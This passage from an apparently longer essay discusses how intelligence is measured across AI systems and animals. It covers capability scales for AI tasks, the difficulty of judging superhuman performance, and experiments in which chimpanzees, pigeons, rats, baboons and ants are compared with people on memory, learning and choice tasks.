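The generality score Γ can mislead unless capability is reported separately alongside it. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 4. The formula gives the first a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 0.43, even though the second can do everything the first can and much more. Γ is useful mainly for comparing systems with similar average performance, which is how Dhar and colleagues introduce it.

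### Rating tasks by what they demand

An average score over many tasks is also a poor guide to performance on the next one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Nobody can tell from that figure which individual problems the model will solve, even if one is known to be very easy and another very hard. Zhou and colleagues think the solution is to describe tasks by the abilities they require.

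They wrote 18 scales, and a question gets a 0 on any scale whose ability or knowledge it doesn't need. Most scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. In one classic question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look for the marble, a reader has to understand that she still thinks it's in the basket. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

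Two of the scales measure features that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it tests. One measures how unusual the question is, since a system may have memorized the answer to a common one. The other measures how much work the question involves. Someone who gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, but the ten together need no more mathematical skill than one. Zhou and colleagues also record how easily someone could guess the answer, which matters most for multiple-choice questions.

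A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues then looked at how the success of 15 AI models changed as each demand increased, and used the resulting curves to estimate the level each model could reach on each scale. These estimates form a capability profile for each model, organized by ability instead of by task.

To predict whether a system will answer a new question correctly, testers can compare its ability profile with the question's demands. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would lead to the opposite prediction, because the system's average level is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model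 to make these predictions, and it did better than methods that didn't use the demand ratings, especially on kinds of task that were not in its training data.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a list of scores predicts little. It also makes the number of tasks less of a problem, since an unlimited number of tasks may draw on a limited number of abilities. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions with similar demands and got consistent results from the much smaller set that remained. *Scales++* (2025) uses sixteen of the scales to choose small sets of test questions.

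But a demand profile can predict only failures that its scales cover. A scale for spatial reasoning would be unlikely to reveal that KataGo has trouble with loops of stones. The published scales suit written questions better than projects that take months or tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also put every demand at level 5 or above into one category, which testers would have to divide to compare machines far more capable than people.

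Demand profiles also allow broader claims than the task-by-task view seems to permit. If a machine had a higher level than people on every scale, testers would have reason to expect it to do better on any task that depends on those abilities, including untried tasks. The machine would dominate people in abilities, and testers could establish this without adding the abilities together.

### Performance that people can't judge

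All these methods depend on someone being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that for many tasks people will lose this ability as machines surpass the best experts. He imagines researchers in 1970 asking grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. The method would have worked for decades, because a program that agreed more often with grandmasters was usually a better player. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other, and the winner is the better player that day even if no one understands why.

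Medicine has no such contest, and testers often score diagnostic programs by how well they agree with experts. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 patients, 50 have cancers that experts can see on a scan and 10 have cancers that no expert can see yet. A program that finds all 60 will appear to have raised ten false alarms and will score worse than one that finds only the 50. Testers can correct the mistake by waiting until the other ten patients develop visible tumors, but Manheim doubts that anyone will check.

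"Superhuman at finding cancer" still has a meaning in this example. The program is superhuman, but the testers failed to notice because they scored it by its agreement with the experts, and no program can beat the experts on that measure. A program can beat them at identifying patients who have cancer, but the testers need another way to find out who was right. Superhuman ability is easier to recognize in mathematics, because people or programs can often check a proof that no person could have found.

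Even a good measure may not show how far ahead a machine is. Manheim considers self-driving cars already superhumanly safe, because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they have to obey speed limits, so their accident records don't show whether they could drive safely at speeds no person could manage. Similarly, when the best people and the best machines both get full marks in a mathematics contest, the result can't show which would do better on harder problems.

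The problem is more serious for the task-by-task view than for the others, because its main attraction was that people could check its claims. It is worst where people have to follow a machine's advice to find out whether it was good. If a program recommends a drug that every doctor thinks is dangerous for the patient, the doctors will probably refuse to prescribe it, and no one will learn whether the program was right. A clinical trial could settle the question, but doctors would first have to agree to give patients a drug they believe will do harm.

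## Where animals exceed people in sensing, navigation and memory

People can tell whether an animal has succeeded at a task even if they can't do it as well themselves. A bat catches the moth or misses it, and a bird finds the seed it is digging for or doesn't. Animals clearly beat people at some such tasks, but it is less clear which of these wins are due to intelligence. In one famous case, a chimpanzee's memory for numerals, it is also unclear whether the animal outperformed people at all.

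### Echoes, compasses and buried seeds

A bat hunting in the dark finds insects by calling and listening for echoes, and most of its calls are too high for people to hear. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so the echo from a moth one meter away returns in just under six thousandths of a second. An echo from one centimeter farther away takes about 58 millionths of a second longer. In the early 1970s, James Simmons trained big brown bats to choose the nearer of two targets, and they succeeded even when the difference was only about a centimeter. As a bat closes in on an insect, it calls more often to update the insect's position, going from about ten calls a second to well over a hundred. Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to find walls and parked cars, but they can't locate flying moths precisely enough to catch them this way.

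Trained homing pigeons regularly return to their lofts from several hundred kilometers away, even from places they have never visited. They use the sun as a compass and correct for the time of day. If researchers keep pigeons under artificial lights that shift their day by six hours, the birds fly roughly 90 degrees off course when the sun is out. In William Keeton's experiments around 1970, magnets on the birds' backs often confused them under heavy cloud but not in sunshine, which suggests that they have a magnetic compass as a backup. To use a compass, a pigeon must also know which direction home is. Researchers still disagree about how it works this out, though pigeons that can't smell often get lost in unfamiliar country.

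Most people navigate much worse than this without instruments. When Jan Souman and colleagues asked volunteers to walk in a straight line through a forest, those who couldn't see the sun walked in circles. Traditional navigators in the Pacific found distant islands using the stars and ocean swells, but only after years of training.

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow from the mountains of western North America, buries pine seeds in autumn and lives on them for much of the following year. Estimates range from about 20,000 to nearly 100,000 seeds per bird, with a few in each of several thousand hiding places. Stephen Vander Wall let nutcrackers hide seeds in an indoor arena and then moved the landmarks at one end by 20 centimeters. At that end the birds dug about 20 centimeters away from their seeds, so they were remembering positions relative to the landmarks, not following a smell.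 Russell Balda and Alan Kamil found that nutcrackers searching for seeds they had hidden in an experimental room still did better than chance after 285 days, though they seem to have made more mistakes than after shorter delays.

Few people have tried to hide thousands of seeds on a mountainside and find them nine months later from memory, so we can only guess how well humans would do. They would presumably do very poorly.

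The evidence for squirrels falls well short of Kelly's claim that they remember several thousand acorns for years. Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman let gray squirrels bury ten hazelnuts each in an outdoor enclosure. When the squirrels returned up to twelve days later, they found more nuts at their own hiding places than at those other squirrels had used. This shows that squirrels remember where they bury nuts, although they can also find them by smell. The experiment didn't test whether they can remember thousands of locations for years. Nutcrackers are a better example of extraordinary animal memory.

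### Ayumu and the vanishing numerals

The best-known case of an animal beating people at a mental task is Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In 2004, researchers there began teaching three mothers and their four-year-old offspring, including Ayumu, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. About a year later, they made the task harder by replacing the remaining numerals with white squares as soon as a chimpanzee touched the first one. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Ayumu did best of the six.

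In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa compared chimpanzees with people by controlling how long numerals stayed visible. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared at scattered positions on a screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, then turned into white squares. A person can't look around the screen in 210 milliseconds, so the player has to take in all five numerals at a glance. A player who guesses has a 1 in 120 chance of touching the five squares in the right order. The chimpanzees Ayumu and Ai each had ten sessions of 50 attempts, and nine university students had one session each.

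At 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% right, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. At 430 milliseconds, Ayumu was significantly ahead because only the students' accuracy had dropped. At 210 milliseconds, the students' accuracy fell to about 40%, while Ayumu's was still nearly 80%. Ai did worse than the average student, and her accuracy also fell as the time got shorter.

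The scoring rule may make the gap at 210 milliseconds look larger than it is, because an attempt counts as correct only if the whole order is right. A player might remember where the lowest few numerals were and guess the order of the rest. That player would be right one time in six after remembering two numerals, half the time after remembering three, and every time after remembering four, because only one numeral would be left. A player who remembers three numerals on 70% of attempts and two on the others would score 40%. One who remembers four on 60% of attempts and three on the others would score 80%. The second player would score twice as high but remember, on average, only about one more numeral.

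Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Matsuzawa went further in NHPR's *The Ultimate Animal Experience?* (2014), where he calls Ayumu's ability "something special for the chimpanzee mind" and says that it doesn't depend on training. These claims go beyond the experiment with timed exposures, which included only one young chimpanzee. The only other chimpanzee in it did worse than the students, so the ability can't be common to all chimpanzees, though it might be common to young ones. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare it to eidetic imagery, a detailed visual memory that they say is fairly common in human children and fades with age. If the comparison is right, National Geographic's *Chimps trump university students at memory task* is probably right to suggest that researchers should test Ayumu against children.

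### What happens when people practice

Ayumu had many practice sessions before the tests that made him famous, but the students had none. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practice, and their accuracy came to match Ayumu's. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students, who did even better. *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013) reports those students' scores.

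| Players | Practice | Correct order of five numerals after 210 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ayumu | Many sessions | About 79% |
| Nine students in the original experiment | None | About 40% |
| Silberberg and Kearns's two people | Yes | About the same as Ayumu |
| Cook and Wilson's two students | Yes | 93% and 97% |

Ayumu's accuracy hardly depended on the exposure time even in his first timed session, but by then he already had a lot of experience of memorizing numerals quickly. He had practiced the untimed version, in which the chimpanzees looked at five numerals for an average of about 650 milliseconds before touching the first.

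The students had their own advantage, having known the numerals since childhood, but it may not have helped them much. In Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, a version of the same article, Sally Boysen of Ohio State University suggests that chimpanzees may have a perceptual advantage and that people's knowledge of counting may get in the way. Practice could have taught Cook and Wilson's students to look at the numerals without thinking about them.

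Matsuzawa was not impressed by the human scores. He told the science writer Virginia Morell that he didn't understand "this need for us to always be superior in all domains", and said a chimpanzee can do the task immediately. His complaint about people's motives may be fair, but it doesn't show whether practice explains the difference. Ayumu had also spent about a year learning the order of the numerals before he saw any white squares, so he did not do the task immediately.

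In a later and more relevant reply, *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa (2021) agrees that people improve when they repeat the test, but says that no one has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with all nine numerals in the untimed version. People usually need ten to twenty seconds to memorize nine positions. If Ayumu is still far ahead of equally practiced people, the original claim may be right and five numerals too few to show it. But Matsuzawa doesn't say how many people practiced or for how long, and the evidence he cites is a video. His report is a good reason to run the experiment properly, but it is much weaker evidence than the published scores for five numerals.

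He also describes how a noise outside once distracted Ayumu just after five numerals had appeared. Ayumu looked away for about ten seconds, turned back to the white squares and touched them in the right order. This probably wasn't luck, and it suggests that the memory lasts much longer than the glance at the numerals. We can't tell whether people's memories would have faded, because nobody reports distracting the trained students in the same way.

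### Theories about a memory that people lack

The trained students' scores make it doubtful that Ayumu has an advantage, but some researchers have proposed explanations for one. In 2012, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that Ayumu has synesthesia, a condition in which numerals might automatically appear colored, and that the colors help him remember. Terhune and colleagues reply that his training didn't involve colors, that there is no evidence that chimpanzees are especially prone to synesthesia, and that the benefit to people who have it is too small to account for his scores.

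Matsuzawa proposes that the common ancestor of chimpanzees and people had a memory like Ayumu's, and that our ancestors lost it as they acquired language. On this theory, a chimpanzee that glimpses an animal in the forest remembers its brown back, its black legs and the white spot on its forehead, whereas a person remembers that it was an antelope. This may be true of what people do without practice, but two students reached 93% and 97% with practice, which makes it harder to believe that people have lost the ability altogether.

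Other tests give a much lower estimate of chimpanzees' working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews many experiments and concludes that chimpanzees can hold two items, give or take one, which is about the level of a child of four or five. The traditional figure for human adults is seven, give or take two. *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, an article in The Conversation by a member of another research team, puts chimpanzees level with seven-year-olds on a different task. Neither estimate suggests that chimpanzees exceed human adults.

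An animal that can hold only two or three items in working memory shouldn't be able to remember the order of five numerals nearly 80% of the time. Either that estimate is too low for Ayumu, or his task measures something other than working memory. Collins notes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that Read and colleagues doubt the task tests working memory at all. A player might briefly remember an image of the screen without being able to do anything else with the information.

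### Numerals up to 19

*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) later compared how quickly chimpanzees and people put numerals in order. The researchers first spent three years and eight months, from 2011 to 2014, training the same six chimpanzees to order numerals up to 19. They then compared the four that had learned the whole range, including Ayumu and Ai, with six people. Each player saw four numerals, such as 5, 10, 12 and 19, and touched them in order. The numerals stayed visible, so the task did not test memory.

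The chimpanzees took about 700 milliseconds on average to touch the first numeral, and the people took about 1,000. All six people slowed down steadily as the number of two-digit numerals increased from none to four, but only two of the four chimpanzees did. Ai went from 727 to 1,328 milliseconds, and a young female called Pal went from 492 to 1,195. Ayumu stayed between 594 and 672 milliseconds throughout, and Cleo varied between 554 and 859 without slowing down steadily.

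The people were more accurate overall. They got between 94% and 100% right, and their mistakes came in sets that mixed one-digit and two-digit numerals, where they sometimes touched 12 before 6. The chimpanzees made mistakes only when a set included two-digit numerals, and Pal made none when all four numerals had two digits. One of the people made no mistakes but took about five or six seconds each time, so Muramatsu and Matsuzawa left that person out of the analysis of speed.

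The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees prioritized speed over accuracy, and acknowledge that years of daily use may have made them faster with the touchscreen. The people had no special training, and nobody told them to hurry. The winner therefore depends on how speed and accuracy are weighted, and little can be inferred about memory from either result. When the researchers did hide two-digit numerals from the chimpanzees, scores generally fell, but part of the difficulty was already present when the numerals were visible.

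### What would settle Ayumu's case

At least one chimpanzee, Ayumu, can remember five numerals after a glance, and so can at least some people after training. These scores don't show how well a typical young chimpanzee or a typical person would do after the same amount of practice. Ayumu was the best of three young chimpanzees, and people who agree to long training on a dull memory task may not be typical either.

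Muramatsu and Matsuzawa suggest testing people without verbal instructions, so that they have to work out the task from the sounds and rewards, as the chimpanzees did. Researchers could then compare how quickly each species learns. The people would already know the numerals, though, so it would be fairer to teach both species the order of nine unfamiliar symbols. Researchers could give ten young chimpanzees, ten children and ten adults the same number of practice attempts, show the symbols for 210 milliseconds, and add symbols until each participant started to fail.

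If the people did as well as the chimpanzees with nine symbols, there would be no reason to think that chimpanzees have a special memory. If most of the chimpanzees managed nine while nearly all the people got stuck at five or six, however long they practiced, Ayumu's win would reflect a real advantage over people. If the chimpanzees improved faster at first but the people eventually caught up, chimpanzees would be better than people at learning the task but not at doing it.

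### Do senses and special memories count as intelligence?

Even if Ayumu's win is genuine, someone might argue that it has nothing to do with intelligence. Bats hear sounds we can't, nutcrackers have a memory that evolved for one job, and Ayumu may simply see a whole screen faster than we do. On this view, a bat's echolocation is no more a sign of intelligence than an eagle's eyesight, and none of the animals in these experiments is more intelligent than people in any respect.

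A bat's ears supply only raw signals. Its brain has to work out from overlapping echoes what is nearby, how far away it is and which way it is moving. Engineers who built a drone that could hunt insects by sound would probably describe its software as AI. Researchers also count perception and memory when they assess machines. *A Definition of AGI* bases half of its total score on vision, hearing and three kinds of memory. It would be inconsistent to credit a computer for recognizing a cat in a photograph but not credit a bat for recognizing a moth by its echo.

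Anyone who wants to exclude the animals' abilities therefore needs a reason that wouldn't also exclude human vision or speech. The reason may be that the animals have better sense organs. Researchers could test this by giving people the same signals, for example by slowing down a bat's echoes until people can hear them. If people could then find a moth as well as the bat does, the bat's advantage would lie in its ears, and if they couldn't, some of it would lie in its brain. The same test would separate the sharpness of a person's eyes from their understanding of what they see, and only the sharpness would be excluded.

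Bats echolocate by instinct, without reasoning, but that is a less convincing reason to exclude echolocation. People also see a chair without reasoning, and young children learn to speak without lessons.

A better reason is that intelligence should be useful for many purposes. Speech easily meets this standard, because people use it to teach, plan, bargain and argue. The nutcracker's memory partly meets it. When Kamil, Balda and colleagues gave several related species memory tests unrelated to seeds, nutcrackers did especially well at remembering positions but had no such advantage with colors. Their memory works for places in general, not only for places with food, but it doesn't seem to extend much further.

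This reason would also exclude some human abilities if applied strictly. Recognizing faces helps with little except dealing with other people, but hardly anyone would leave it out of an account of the human mind. Usefulness is also a matter of degree, so it supports giving a narrow ability less weight rather than none. So someone can accept that echolocation takes intelligence and still deny that bats are more intelligent than people.

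The same rule should apply to Ayumu and to people. Read and colleagues cite studies linking people's working memory to reasoning and to success at school, including one in which working memory at age five predicted school results six years later better than IQ did. If Ayumu's task measures that kind of memory, his score of 79% and the trained students' scores of 93% and 97% are all evidence of intelligence. If it only measures how quickly a player can take in a picture, the students' scores are no more evidence of intelligence than his.

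## Where animals beat people at learning and choice

Researchers have reported several cases in which monkeys or pigeons do better than people at learning from experience or at choosing the better of two options. Most accounts of intelligence treat learning and choosing as central, so these cases are harder to dismiss than a bat's echolocation, which could be put down to good hearing, or a nutcracker's memory, which could be seen as specialized for one task.

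### A shortcut that most students missed

People often keep using a method that works even after a better one becomes available. To find out whether monkeys do the same, Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, trained 60 students, 22 capuchin monkeys and 7 rhesus macaques to play a computer game. Players had to move a cursor to a striped square, then to a dotted square, then to a blue triangle that appeared after the two squares. Four students and two capuchins didn't complete the training. The other players each had 192 trials, and in half of these the triangle was visible from the start. In those trials, players could win by going straight to the triangle, but nobody told the students this.

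All 27 monkeys took the shortcut in more than 5% of the trials that offered it, and 19 of them took it at the first opportunity. Only 22 of the 56 students took it in more than 5% of those trials, and only one took it at the first opportunity. Among the students who used it, the median first use came at the 43rd opportunity out of 96.

In an earlier version of the game, the squares lit up only briefly, so players had to remember where they were. Baboons took the shortcut in 99% of trials, while only 7.5% of people took it in more than 5% of trials. Watzek and colleagues suspected that monkeys skip the sequence because it strains their working memory. They therefore left the squares on the screen in the new version, but the monkeys still took the shortcut.

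Watzek and colleagues now think a better explanation is that people learn the rule more firmly, perhaps because they can put it into words. The students needed a median of 56 trials to complete the training, compared with 1,008 for the macaques and 2,316 for the capuchins. Unlike the monkeys, the students also made more mistakes with the full sequence just after taking the shortcut, as if changing methods took effort. But if a weakly learned rule is easier to drop, slow learners should have taken the shortcut more often than faster learners of the same species. Training time made no significant difference, which fits the explanation less well.

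### The Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant on a television game show picks one of three closed doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the doors the contestant didn't pick, always revealing a goat. He then lets the contestant keep the original door or switch to the other closed one.

Switching doors wins the car two times in three. The first choice is right only one time in three, and whenever it is wrong, the host has to open the only other door with a goat, so the car is behind the door he left closed. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, and stay with their first choice. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer in 1990, she received about 10,000 letters, and 92% of them disagreed with her.

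In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, Herbranson and Schroeder (2010) gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys. After a pigeon pecked one, a computer turned off a losing key, and the pigeon pecked again. The pigeons switched keys on 36% of trials on the first day and on 96% by the thirtieth. Six students played 200 rounds of the same game on a touchscreen, with no mention of doors or goats. They switched on 57% of the first 50 rounds and 66% of the last 50.

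The pigeons were responding to the odds and did not simply prefer switching. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the odds so that staying won two times in three, six other pigeons learned to stay, and by the fifteenth day they switched on only 4% of trials. Six other students still switched on 28% of their last 50 rounds.

Herbranson and Schroeder suggest that people try to work out the odds in the Monty Hall puzzle by reasoning, usually incorrectly, while pigeons learn which choice has been rewarded more often. The mathematician Paul Erdős apparently also had to learn from results. He rejected his colleagues' explanations and accepted the answer only after seeing a computer simulate many rounds.

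### Categories without a simple rule

Rats have beaten people at a picture-sorting task. Jarrett (2014), in *Rats outperformed humans on this learning task*, describes an experiment in which Ben Vermaercke and colleagues taught 16 rats and 24 people to tell target patterns from others. The patterns were light and dark stripes that varied in width and angle. In one version, a single feature identified the targets, so a player could learn a rule such as "choose the narrow stripes". In the other, the targets depended on both width and angle, and no simple rule worked.

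The researchers then showed the rats and people new patterns. Both groups did about equally well when one feature was enough. When both features mattered, the rats did as well as before, but the people did worse. Vermaercke and colleagues think the people kept looking for a rule they could state, while the rats judged how similar each new pattern was to the targets they had seen.

According to *Selective attention in rat visual category learning*, people and monkeys learn one-feature categories faster than two-feature ones, while pigeons learn both at the same rate. Some researchers take this as evidence that primates have a separate mental system for rules. Others think that all these species learn in the same way, and primates are just better at attending to one feature and ignoring the rest. If so, people may also struggle with two-feature categories because they pay too much attention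 to one feature at a time, even if they aren't trying to put a rule into words.

### Do people naturally match probabilities?

In the Monty Hall game, the students ended up switching about two thirds of the time, which is also how often switching wins. Herbranson and Schroeder saw this as a case of *probability matching*, which means choosing each option as often as it wins. Matching is a poor strategy. If one button wins on 70% of trials and another on the remaining 30%, someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who matches wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

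The students' average is weak evidence that any of them were matching. They differed so much that the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from 45% to 86%, so some may have switched nearly every time and others about half the time.

Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, found that matching depends on the game, although many psychologists have treated it as the natural human response. They paid people for each correct guess about which of two or three shapes would win, and gave Guinea baboons wheat pellets for the same task. One shape won 70% of the time. With two shapes, people chose the better one about 70% of the time at first, but significantly more often by halfway through the 240 trials. With three shapes, they moved further toward always choosing the best one. The baboons mostly chose the best shape in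 both games. They stopped doing so only when the researchers let them correct each mistake and still get the food, so that they lost little by choosing wrong.

Saldana and colleagues think people match because they suspect a pattern in the sequence of winners and keep trying to find it. With three shapes, looking for a pattern takes more effort, so people are more likely to give up and choose the best shape. A rival theory is that matching is a quick intuitive response that people correct only if they think harder, but this doesn't easily explain why people did better in the more complicated game. The pattern theory also has trouble explaining another experiment that Saldana and colleagues cite, in which people still matched when they had to predict a whole batch of trials at once, with no sequence to search.

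### Why looking for rules can pay

In all these games, people seem to have done badly partly because they looked for rules and stuck to those they found. Outside such games, this is often a good habit. Saldana and colleagues cite experiments in which people who matched when the sequence was random were also better at predicting sequences that had a pattern. Someone who always chose the most common winner would never have found the pattern.

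*Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (2015) describes a task in which the human habit helps. Suppose a player learns that signals A and B each call for the left button, but together call for the right one. With another pair of signals, each calls for the right button, but together they call for the left. The rule is that a combination calls for the opposite of its parts. The player then learns that C and D each call for the left button, and must guess which button they call for together. Most people applied the rule and chose the right button. All the rats and pigeons chose as if the combination meant the same as its parts, which it resembles.

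Experts can suffer from the same habit. Watzek and colleagues cite a study in which a familiar solution kept expert chess players from seeing a better one, and their performance fell to the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Their knowledge of chess is still worth having because it helps them in most positions.

An animal may win a task because of something it does badly. The capuchins may have given up the sequence easily because they had never learned it well. They got 86% of all their trials right, while the students got 97%. Someone counting wins would credit the monkeys with finding the shortcut and the students with learning the rule quickly, even if one difference between the species explains both results. The total would depend on how many tasks of each kind were counted. Legg and Hutter's measure would presumably favor the human habit, since it gives the most weight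 to environments with simple rules.

The habit varies among people. At a zoo in Atlanta, children aged seven to ten were at least four times as likely as adults to take the shortcut in the original version of the game, though more than half of the children still didn't. The Himba, a seminomadic people in Namibia, also took it more often than American students. Schooling might explain both differences if it teaches people that each problem has one correct method.

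Other animals look for rules too. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) reports that rats, like people, learned a complicated task by testing one possible rule after another. People may be more inclined than other animals to search for rules, but the difference is probably one of degree. Animals can also have useful habits that fail in artificial games. In the experiments in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings chose badly when an early signal about food was of no use to them. In the wild, a bird that learns early that no food is coming can look elsewhere.

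### Ants with a heavy load, pigeons with tissue slides

The habit of looking for rules doesn't explain every animal success. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, published in December 2024, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people a version of the "piano movers puzzle", which involves getting an awkwardly shaped object through narrow gaps. The object was a large T, sized to suit each species. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which often haul prey back to the nest together. People held the load somewhat as ants do, by pulling on handles fitted with force meters.

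When moving a load, ants did better in groups than alone, while people did worse, according to Nautilus' *The collective power of ants*. The researchers credit the ant groups with a "collective memory". Once a group was moving in one direction, it tended to keep going, which helped it avoid repeating mistakes. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, adds that ants in a nest are sisters with common interests, so they cooperate much more than they compete. People in a group each have their own idea of where the load should go and have to agree on one.

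Pigeons have also learned to recognize cancer. In 2015, Richard Levenson and colleagues trained pigeons to peck one button for images of benign breast tissue and another for malignant tissue. After about two weeks, the birds were right roughly 85% of the time, and they could also classify new images. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* puts their performance level with that of experienced pathologists, but calls it "ordinary pattern recognition". Recognizing patterns is also a large part of how pathologists examine a slide, so that description doesn't make the pigeons' performance unintelligent.

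### Macphail's argument

These results might have less to do with intelligence than they seem to. In 1987, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that when one species of vertebrate does better than another on a test of intelligence, it is probably because it perceives the problem more easily, finds the response easier to make or wants the reward more. He doubted that the species differed in intellect at all, except for people, because they have language.

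*Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) illustrates the argument with research on *learning sets*, which test whether animals get better at learning with experience. In each problem, the animal chooses between two new objects, one of which always earns a reward. The animal can only guess on the first trial. After that, it should stay with its first choice if that was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. In Harry Harlow's experiments, monkeys chose correctly on the second trial about 65% of the time in early problems and about 98% after some 60 problems.

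Rats did much worse with similar objects. After 78 problems, they were right only about 75% of the time on the second to tenth trials, even though the later trials gave them more chances to learn. But rats rely much more on smell than on sight, and when other researchers replaced the objects with smells, rats improved much faster and rivaled the monkeys. So their lower scores with objects don't show that monkeys are more intelligent.

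The design of a display can matter as much as the choice of sense. When Zentall and his colleagues showed pigeons three colored lights and rewarded them for pecking the odd one out, the birds made little progress. Other pigeons learned the task very quickly with 25 lights, even though a random peck had only a 4% chance of being right. The odd light probably stood out better against 24 matching ones.

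Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute, because whenever a species fails a test, someone can say it would have passed a better one. Zentall treats the hypothesis as a challenge to keep improving the tests. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes another approach, which is to compare the details of each species' performance as well as whether it succeeds. If pigeons and monkeys solve a problem in the same way, they should find the same examples hard and make the same kinds of mistakes.

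Although Zentall uses the argument to defend animals that do badly, it applies equally when people do badly. A fair test would have to make these things as equal as possible:

- how easily each species can tell the stimuli apart
- how easily it can make the required response
- how much it wants the reward
- what it knows about the task, including anything the experimenter says
- how much practice it has had with this task and similar ones

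Practice is especially hard to equalize, as it was with Ayumu. If one species learns faster than another, researchers can match the number of trials or the standard they reach, but not both. Watzek and colleagues trained every player in the shortcut game to 80% accuracy, so the monkeys practiced the sequence far more than the students did. Since practice usually strengthens people's habits, the extra practice should have made it harder for the monkeys to drop the sequence.

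### What survives a fair test

The pigeons' win at the Monty Hall problem mostly disappears once we account for differences in practice, reward and what they had to learn. Herbranson and Schroeder gave the students 200 trials, while the pigeons took more than 2,000 trials over about 25 days to settle on switching. The pigeons were also hungry and playing for grain, while the students were playing for points. By the last day, each pigeon began at least 94% of its trials by pecking the same outer key, so it only had to learn to peck that key and then whichever other key lit up.

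*Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children* (Mazur and Kahlbaugh, 2012) tested pigeons and college students again, and the students started switching on most trials much sooner. In both groups, some individuals came close to switching every time, but most did not. When the researchers raised switching's chance of winning to 90%, all the students and all but one pigeon learned to switch on nearly every trial. This suggests that much of the difficulty, for pigeons as well as people, is noticing which choice wins more often.

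People did better still when they had to work out the game for themselves. Watzek, Whitham and colleagues (2018), in *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas*, told 100 students only how to move the cursor and which sounds meant right and wrong. The students learned to switch on most trials, significantly more often than capuchins playing the same game. Watzek and colleagues suspect that even a few sentences of instruction can lead people to theorize instead of learning from the results. But Herbranson and Schroeder's instructions were short too, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

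The students then read the usual story about the car and the goats, as did others who had played an unrelated game. Among those who didn't already know the puzzle, only 32 of 162 chose to switch, and having played the Monty Hall game made little difference. So people can learn the right strategy from experience and still fail to recognize it in a written puzzle. This is a weakness, but it doesn't show that pigeons are better at the written puzzle, because they can't read it.

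The ants' advantage depends on how people are allowed to cooperate. According to Kowatek's *Ants vs. humans*, a repost of a press report, ants did better than people in some trials when researchers stopped people from speaking or gesturing. This restriction makes the two species more alike in one way, because ants can't talk, but it also takes away people's usual way of coordinating. When people could communicate, a group did about as well as its average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. Feinerman told Nautilus that one person still finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does. Ants gain more from working together, but they aren't better at the puzzle in general.

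The pigeons that sorted tissue images at most matched experts, and on a narrower task. A pathologist also has to decide what kind of cancer a patient has and how advanced it is. Levenson and colleagues found that the pigeons could learn to spot tiny calcium deposits in new mammograms, but when the task was to tell harmless masses from cancerous ones, the pigeons only memorized the training images and couldn't classify new ones.

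The rats' win is more convincing, even though they were trying to escape from water and the people were only trying to make a green triangle appear. Weaker motivation should have made the people do worse on both versions of the task, but they matched the rats when one feature was enough and fell behind only when both mattered. This is only one experiment, but the difference in motivation probably doesn't explain the result.

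The baboons also have a real advantage in the guessing game with two shapes, since both species played for rewards they could use. But the advantage is small, because a player who chose the better shape 80% of the time would win 62% of the trials, compared with 70% for one who always chose it.

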